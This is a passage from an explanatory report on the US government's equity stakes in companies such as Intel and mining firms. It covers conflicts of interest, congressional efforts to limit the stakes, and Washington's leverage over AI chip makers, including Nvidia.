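It is also unclear how much the stake contributed to the rise. SoftBank paid $23 a share, more than the government did, which suggests investors already saw value in Intel, although reports of a federal stake were circulating by then. Nvidia announced a $5 billion investment less than a month after the government's deal. Supporters can reasonably argue that federal backing reassured both companies. But that argument is awkward for the administration, because its own lawyer had urged Intel during the negotiations to consider what official support could be worth in winning business. If part of the gain came from officials steering customers toward Intel, that gain is evidence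 of the favouritism Cato warns about, and some of it came from business Intel's competitors lost.

The policy was meant to secure domestic production of chips and minerals. Rising share prices don't show that it has done so, because a company's shares can double while its plant is years from completion. Neither the Thacker Pass project nor the Alaska project has produced anything yet.

### Favouritism and conflicts of interest

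Officials can also play favourites with grants, so replacing equity stakes with grants would not remove the problem. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration announced a series of energy awards in the weeks before the midterm elections. The awards, which involved no equity, included $42 million for a gas pipeline supported by Mike Lawler, a Republican in a close House race in New York. Lawler joined two cabinet secretaries for the announcement. Vice President JD Vance promised support for an oil refinery in Texas while campaigning for the Republican Senate candidate there.

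Ownership gives the government a continuing financial interest in a company, whereas a grant gives it none once the money is paid. In Alaska, the Defense Department stands to receive 12.3 million Trilogy shares for about $123,000 if the first phase of the road is completed. At the deal's price of $2.17 a share, they would be worth nearly $27 million. Other parts of the government decide on the road's permits, and the department has promised to help arrange the road's financing. The sum is trivial for Washington and is unlikely to sway anyone by itself. The arrangement would be more troubling in a larger deal, where an agency's decision could affect the value of billions of dollars of government-owned stock.

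Private interests are a separate problem. Reason's *Trump has used taxpayer money to purchase stakes in dozens of companies* (2026) cites Vulcan Elements, a magnet maker that received a $620 million loan from the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital. The president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner in 1789 Capital, a venture firm that had invested in Vulcan. That connection doesn't prove anyone intervened, and the United States does need magnet makers, but the public cannot compare Vulcan's application with those the office turned down.

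The president also has money in Intel. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Trump had bought the company's bonds after the government took its stake. A bondholder gains much less than a shareholder when a company thrives, but benefits when federal support makes default less likely. The White House routinely says that outside financial institutions manage Trump's portfolio and that neither he nor his family directs it. That answers the suspicion that Trump chose the bonds to profit from the deal, but the conflict remains because he signs disclosures that list the holdings and can therefore know which companies they are in. A blind trust would address this, but the main federal conflict-of-interest law exempts presidents, so Trump does not have to set one up.

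### What the public can see

The current stakes have no equivalent of the special inspector general and oversight panel of 2008, and the government publishes no single list of what it owns, what it paid and what the holdings are worth. Think tanks keep their own tallies. Taylor-Kale put the total at about 30 deals in July 2026, while Cato counted SandboxAQ as the 23rd. The totals depend on the date and on whether the tally includes arrangements such as the U.S. Steel golden share.

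Much of the detailed information about these deals is public because securities law requires listed companies to report important contracts. That is why the share counts and warrant prices at Lithium Americas and Trilogy are known. Privately held start-ups have no such duty, so outsiders depend on what the agency chooses to release about their deals. The problem could grow quickly, since the Defense Department's new Economic Defense Unit has a mandate to arrange deals worth up to $200 billion, according to Taylor-Kale.

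Members of Congress have also had trouble getting answers. At a Senate hearing that Press describes, Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, asked for the legal basis of the Pentagon's stakes. Assistant Secretary Michael Cadenazzi replied that department lawyers had worked on a legal basis and that he would ask for it again. When Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman, asked how long that would take, Cadenazzi would not give a date.

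### What Congress has done

Congress had a chance to settle the matter in 2026, because most of the Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September, but it postponed the decision. The stopgap spending law extends government funding to 11 December. The August draft of the law's extensions section, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moves the Act's expiry to the same day without changing its terms. The Senate passed the stopgap by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026), and Trump signed it on 2 September.

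A fuller renewal has been waiting since the spring. In April the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 and regulate equity stakes under it. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) sets out the conditions:

- The government could not buy shares if that would leave it with 15% or more of a company.
- An official would first have to report to Congress that the company could not raise equity privately on reasonable commercial terms.
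- Congress would receive the deal documents within ten days, and an annual report on each holding's value.
- The government would have to sell as soon as that was commercially feasible.

These rules would provide much of the missing ledger, and the requirement to try private investors first resembles Press's test. The 15% limit is less strict than it looks and would probably have allowed the MP Materials deal, since the department's potential holding was really about 13%. It would have ruled out a holding like the Pentagon's 40% of a smelting venture with Korea Zinc, if the department had relied on the Act. The limit would not apply to the Intel stake, because the Commerce Department used the CHIPS Act.

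The bill would also loosen some controls. Congress must now approve spending above $50 million in advance, unless the president waives the requirement. The bill would end both the requirement and the waiver, and Congress would only have to be notified of spending above $100 million. Since presidents of both parties have used the waiver regularly, Congress would lose a power it seldom gets to exercise. But the sums are rising fast. The Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for the Act's programmes in fiscal 2027, more than twice what Congress has provided since 2020. In another Cato analysis, *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) already regards the Act as a general-purpose means of subsidising favoured industries.

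On conflicts of interest, the House bill would deny the Act's financial incentives to any company in which the president, vice president, certain senior officials or their close family hold at least 20% of a class of shares. An amendment text on the House Rules Committee's website sets a much stricter standard for the Office of Strategic Capital, treating any equity interest above a trivial amount as significant. The Senate Armed Services Committee reportedly voted down a ban on stakes in businesses with ties to the president, the president's family or the cabinet. Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat on the committee, said Republicans had rejected it.

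That committee's annual defence bill would give the Office of Strategic Capital an explicit power to buy shares. *Congress rejected Pentagon office's equity power* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Congress had already told the office it lacked this power. According to *Senate Panel Seeks to Limit Pentagon Equity Stakes in Firms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), the new account would hold $250 million for the first year, which the office could spend only on critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reports that the bill would also create an oversight board and require briefings to Congress.

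The Cato Institute (2026) accuses the committee of writing a "power grab into law". It has a point about precedent, since an account that starts at $250 million can grow. In the short run, though, the bill would probably restrain the Pentagon more than help it. The MP deal and the L3Harris investment would each have exceeded the first year's funding, and missiles are not on the list of permitted industries. Like the House bill, the defence bill would leave the Commerce and Energy departments' existing stakes alone. The defence bill had not become law when Press wrote in September 2026.

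Republicans may also have a practical reason to set limits while they can. Progressive Democrats are already considering how they might use the government's stakes for their own goals after the 2028 election, according to *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026). Intel's contract would restrict how a Democratic administration voted the government's shares in the company, but in later deals that administration could ask for labour or climate conditions and cite the Trump administration's reading of the law as its authority.

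## 2026: more stakes and Washington's leverage over AI chip supply

The government kept investing while Congress debated limits. In June 2026, *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), listed 29 deals worth $26.5 billion. By late November, CFR's tracker showed 49 investments worth $30.8 billion, according to *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The 20 added since June average about $215 million each, and Intel's $8.9 billion still makes up more than a quarter of the total.

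On 1 December CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* counted companies instead of deals. CFR's figure is higher partly because one company can have several deals. CFR also includes the International Development Finance Corporation. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* counts each company once. It excludes the Corporation because Congress expressly allowed the agency to buy shares, but includes golden shares, unused warrants and pending deals.

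The portfolio now reaches well beyond chips and minerals. It includes 35% of a company competing for oil business in Venezuela, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. The Commerce Department has also sought stakes in young companies in return for CHIPS Act research money, and one of them, xLight, is developing lasers for the machines that print chips. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has offered the government a 5% stake, which would make it part-owner of a very large user of AI chips, though not a manufacturer of them.

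### Intel's place in AI chips

Intel is the only large chip manufacturer in the portfolio, and it makes few AI chips. Its main product for AI data centres is the Xeon, a general-purpose processor that works alongside the AI chips. Nvidia remains the dominant supplier of AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, but TSMC makes most of those too. Nvidia has overtaken Apple as TSMC's biggest customer, according to Cult of Mac's *The real story behind the Apple/Intel chips deal*.

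Intel's foundry lost $10.4 billion over the four quarters before July 2026. On 18 November Tan announced the first outside customer for 18A, the manufacturing process Intel is relying on for much of its recovery. Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, reports that the customer will use a variant, 18A-P, which entered trial production in June. Tan put the yield, the share of chips that work, at 70%, but did not say how Intel measured it. Intel has not named the customer or disclosed the size of the order, so outsiders cannot tell whether it involves AI chips.

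Intel may get into AI chips sooner through packaging, the step that joins several pieces of silicon into one processor. Rojas notes that packaging has become as serious a bottleneck as making the silicon. A designer can have TSMC make the pieces and Intel join them. Microsoft, which designs both AI chips and ordinary server processors, announced in November that it would use Intel's packaging for one of its chips, but the companies did not disclose which kind. Analysts at GF Securities expect Apple to use the same packaging for Baltra, a custom chip due in 2027 or 2028, according to Wccftech.

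The other agreements have less to do with AI chips than they may appear to. Nvidia's $5 billion investment in Intel came with a plan for Intel to build general-purpose processors for Nvidia's AI systems, but it left production of Nvidia's AI chips at TSMC. Apple's agreement reportedly covers processors for Macs and iPhones. TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm* lists companies that were reportedly evaluating 14A, Intel's next manufacturing process, in September 2026. Companies can evaluate a process without ordering anything, so this is evidence of little more than interest.

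The mining stakes have very little to do with AI chips. Lithium goes mainly into batteries. Trilogy's copper, cobalt and germanium have uses in electronics, but its deposits have no road or mine. MP Materials is the most relevant, because hard drives and some chipmaking machines contain rare-earth magnets. A magnet shortage could therefore delay new chip plants or data centres, but owning part of MP gives the government no say over who gets AI chips.

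### What the Intel contract controls

The Intel contract affects chip supply most directly through warrants that would penalise Intel's shareholders if the company gave up control of its foundry. This helps preserve an American alternative to TSMC, which will matter for AI chips if Intel learns to make them competitively. Intel has kept the foundry, but there is no public evidence that it would have sold the business without the warrants. The contract doesn't let the Commerce Department choose Intel's customers, set its prices or decide which chips it makes first.

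The government had already imposed such a limit without owning shares. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Intel's grant contract required it to keep at least 50.1% of the foundry if it turned the business into a separate private company. But a threat to withhold grants loses its force once the company has the money, whereas the warrants remain a deterrent until August 2030.

The Defense Production Act also gives the government a more direct power over factory output. It allows the government to require American manufacturers to fill defence orders before those of other customers, and it applies to Intel's factories whether or not the government owns any of the company. Neither the Act nor anything in the Intel contract applies to TSMC's plants in Taiwan, where most of the leading AI chips are made.

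### Finding customers for Intel

During the 2025 negotiations, a government lawyer suggested to Intel that the administration could help it with customers. Apple is the best-documented case since then. In August 2025 its chief executive, Tim Cook, went to Washington to argue against a proposed 100% tariff on imported chips. MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes Trump and Lutnick urging Cook in those meetings to have Intel make some of Apple's chips. Apple won an exemption from the tariff after pledging to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States.

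Trump announced the Apple agreement on 18 June 2026 in a post saying he had "decided to help Intel" (Valinsky, 2026, *Trump says Intel has struck deal with Apple to make chips*). According to iDrop News' *The Prodigal Chipmaker Returns*, the Journal had reported in May that the administration "played a key role in bringing Apple to the table" and that Lutnick had spent the past year encouraging several large technology companies to work with Intel.

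There is fairly good evidence that officials pushed Apple toward Intel, but it is much less clear that their pressure was decisive. Cult of Mac points out that the Journal did not describe the Intel request as an explicit condition of the tariff exemption. Apple also had commercial reasons to agree. TSMC's limited capacity had held back supplies of the iPhone 17, and a second foundry would strengthen Apple's position in negotiations with TSMC. Wccftech also reports that Intel's offer undercuts TSMC's wafer prices by 25%. Still, the prospect of a 100% tariff gave Apple good reason to take the president's suggestion seriously.

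Experts cited in eWeek's *White House Encouraged Apple to Use Intel Foundry* (2026) expect Apple to keep relying on Taiwan's TSMC for most of its chips despite the agreement. Apple and Intel have not disclosed which chips Intel will make, how many or when.

The administration reportedly put similar pressure on Nvidia and SpaceX before they signed their own agreements with Intel. But when Nvidia announced its investment in September 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that the administration had played no part in the partnership. Huang had an obvious reason to present the deal as an ordinary business decision, though the reports of pressure on Nvidia are far less detailed than the account of Cook's meetings.

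Officials did not need a stake in Intel to do any of this. The tariff gave them leverage over Apple. Cook appeared at the White House with Trump on 6 August 2025 to announce new investments, more than two weeks before Intel agreed to issue the shares. If officials had already brought up Intel with Apple by then, they were promoting the company before the government became a shareholder.

The stake may have changed how closely officials follow Intel's business. Cult of Mac reports that Tan visits the Commerce Department about once a month and regularly discusses customers with Lutnick by phone. Intel's chief financial officer also gives quarterly briefings to Bill Frauenhofer, who handles semiconductors for the administration. The department would also have monitored Intel under the old grant contract, but that contract covered factory construction, while these conversations are partly about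 sales.

Trump has also cited the government's stake when promoting Intel to a potential customer. According to Wccftech, again citing the Journal, he praised Intel to Cook at a meeting and said the government had gained "tens of billions of dollars" on its stake. An order from Cook's company could increase that gain, though this doesn't prove that Trump promoted Intel in order to raise the value of the shares.

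### Nvidia: influence without a stake

The government owns no part of Nvidia but has influenced it at least as much as it has influenced Intel, mainly through export controls. Nvidia needs a licence from the Commerce Department to sell advanced AI chips to China. In 2025 the administration agreed to allow some sales in exchange for 15% of the revenue, and that December it let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 in exchange for 25%.

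These terms can bring in more money from Chinese sales than a large shareholding would. If Nvidia sells $1 billion of H200s to China, and half of that is profit before the government takes its cut, the government collects $250 million, or 25% of sales. If it instead owned 10% of Nvidia and charged nothing, its share of the profit would be $50 million, and it would receive cash only if Nvidia paid a dividend or the government sold shares.

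The revenue shares have legal problems of their own. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the main export-control law forbids fees for processing licence applications. In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, which lets it collect its share when Taiwanese-made H200s enter the United States on their way to China. The charge therefore looks like an import tax, although its purpose is to take a share of export sales.

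The administration's influence went further in November 2026, when Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid national security concerns. The board's chair said it did not intend to bring him back. Trump asked Vice President Vance to work with the board, according to New York Times reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026). Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* cites a Semafor report that Trump also joined a board meeting by phone. The directors voted unanimously to reinstate Huang eleven days after he left.

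Nvidia confirmed that its board had relied on input from "senior levels of the United States government" in concluding that Huang posed no national security risk. Trump told the Journal that he had assured the board that the administration would not punish Nvidia for possible violations of export controls or securities laws if it rehired Huang, Osmonbekov reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating the company at the time.

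*Trump’s 'assurance' to Nvidia’s board over national security* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a governance expert who thought Huang's return became inevitable once the directors no longer faced legal danger. That may be a little too strong, since the directors also had a business reason to bring him back. Nvidia's shares had fallen after Huang left and rose more than 30% on the day he returned. But an ordinary shareholder, even one with 10% of the company, could not have offered the board protection from federal enforcement. That protection may be temporary, because a later administration could still pursue recent violations.

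### What a stake in Nvidia would add

Trump has since considered making the government a shareholder in Nvidia too. On 24 November he told the New York Post that he had thought about asking for equity but had not raised it, and that it was "probably not too late" (Faisal, *Trump Is Seriously Considering a US Government Stake in Nvidia, Semafor Reports*, 2026). A week later Semafor cited senior White House officials who said people should take the idea seriously. At that point Trump had not proposed a stake to Nvidia, and the White House had disclosed no size, price or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026).

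The Intel deal would be hard to repeat with Nvidia, which has no pending federal grants. Intel was waiting for billions of dollars in grants that the government could turn into shares. Ten percent of Nvidia would cost hundreds of billions of dollars at market prices, many times the value of every deal CFR has counted. Unless Congress provided that money, the administration would have to ask for a much smaller stake or offer something else for the shares, such as favourable regulatory decisions on export licences or enforcement.

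Primack (2026) argues in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* that Trump already has leverage over Huang and has shown he can bully the board. If so, shares would add fairly little to the government's immediate influence. They would give it a claim on Nvidia's worldwide profits, as well as votes, unless it agreed to restrict its voting as it did at Intel. The stake could also outlast the personal relationship between Trump and Huang.

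Congress may make a deal harder. Members of both parties are investigating whether restricted AI chips reached China, and House members accused Huang of being evasive after he testified behind closed doors on 1 December. Lutnick has agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee after he backed out once and Senator Tim Scott, a Republican, threatened to subpoena him.

### Regulating chipmakers while owning part of one

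The Commerce Department holds the government's Intel shares and also decides which chips American companies may export. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute points out that the government now acts as regulator, customer, financier and shareholder at once. *Government Ownership Stakes in Companies Becoming Routine Under Trump* (DeHaven, 2026) warns that decisions on trade, contracts and subsidies can change the value of the government's own holdings, which gives competitors reason to doubt its fairness. AMD, for example, competes with Intel in server processors and needs Commerce's permission to sell its AI chips in China.

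The sums are large enough to make the concern reasonable. Once the government has received all 433.3 million shares, every $1 change in Intel's share price will change the value of its stake by $433 million. The stake peaked at $61 billion in 2026 and had fallen to about $41 billion by late October, according to 金融界. DeHaven also warns that if a company in the portfolio falters, the government will have an added incentive to protect its investment with more public money. That seems a particular risk at Intel, whose foundry still loses billions of dollars a year.

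Defenders of the stake can argue that a passive shareholding changes little. The government must vote with Intel's directors on most matters, and officials don't keep the profits. The government also wanted Intel to succeed long before it owned shares, because depending on Taiwan is dangerous. A White House spokesman told Osmonbekov that the investments are meant to secure supply chains and bring them back to the United States.

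The Nvidia episode gives this reply some support. When a reporter asked whether Nvidia's falling share price had influenced his efforts for Huang, Trump answered "Probably so", though he put more weight on the long term (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved'*). The president evidently cares about the share prices of important chipmakers even when the government owns none of the stock, though his personal accounts do hold Nvidia shares. The revenue shares also create a conflict without any government shareholding, because the department that judges whether a chip is too dangerous to sell to China now brings in more money when it approves the sale.

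But the reply is a stronger reason to believe the government won't run Intel than to believe rivals can trust its decisions. AMD cannot tell whether the Commerce Department considered the government's Intel stake when ruling on an AMD export licence, and the contract's limits on how the government votes its shares don't affect licensing. Moving the shares to an independent holder would help. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York placed the government's controlling stake in the insurer AIG in a trust run by three independent trustees. A similar trust for Intel would separate the officials who issue export licences from those who manage the shares, although it would not stop a president from promoting Intel to its customers.
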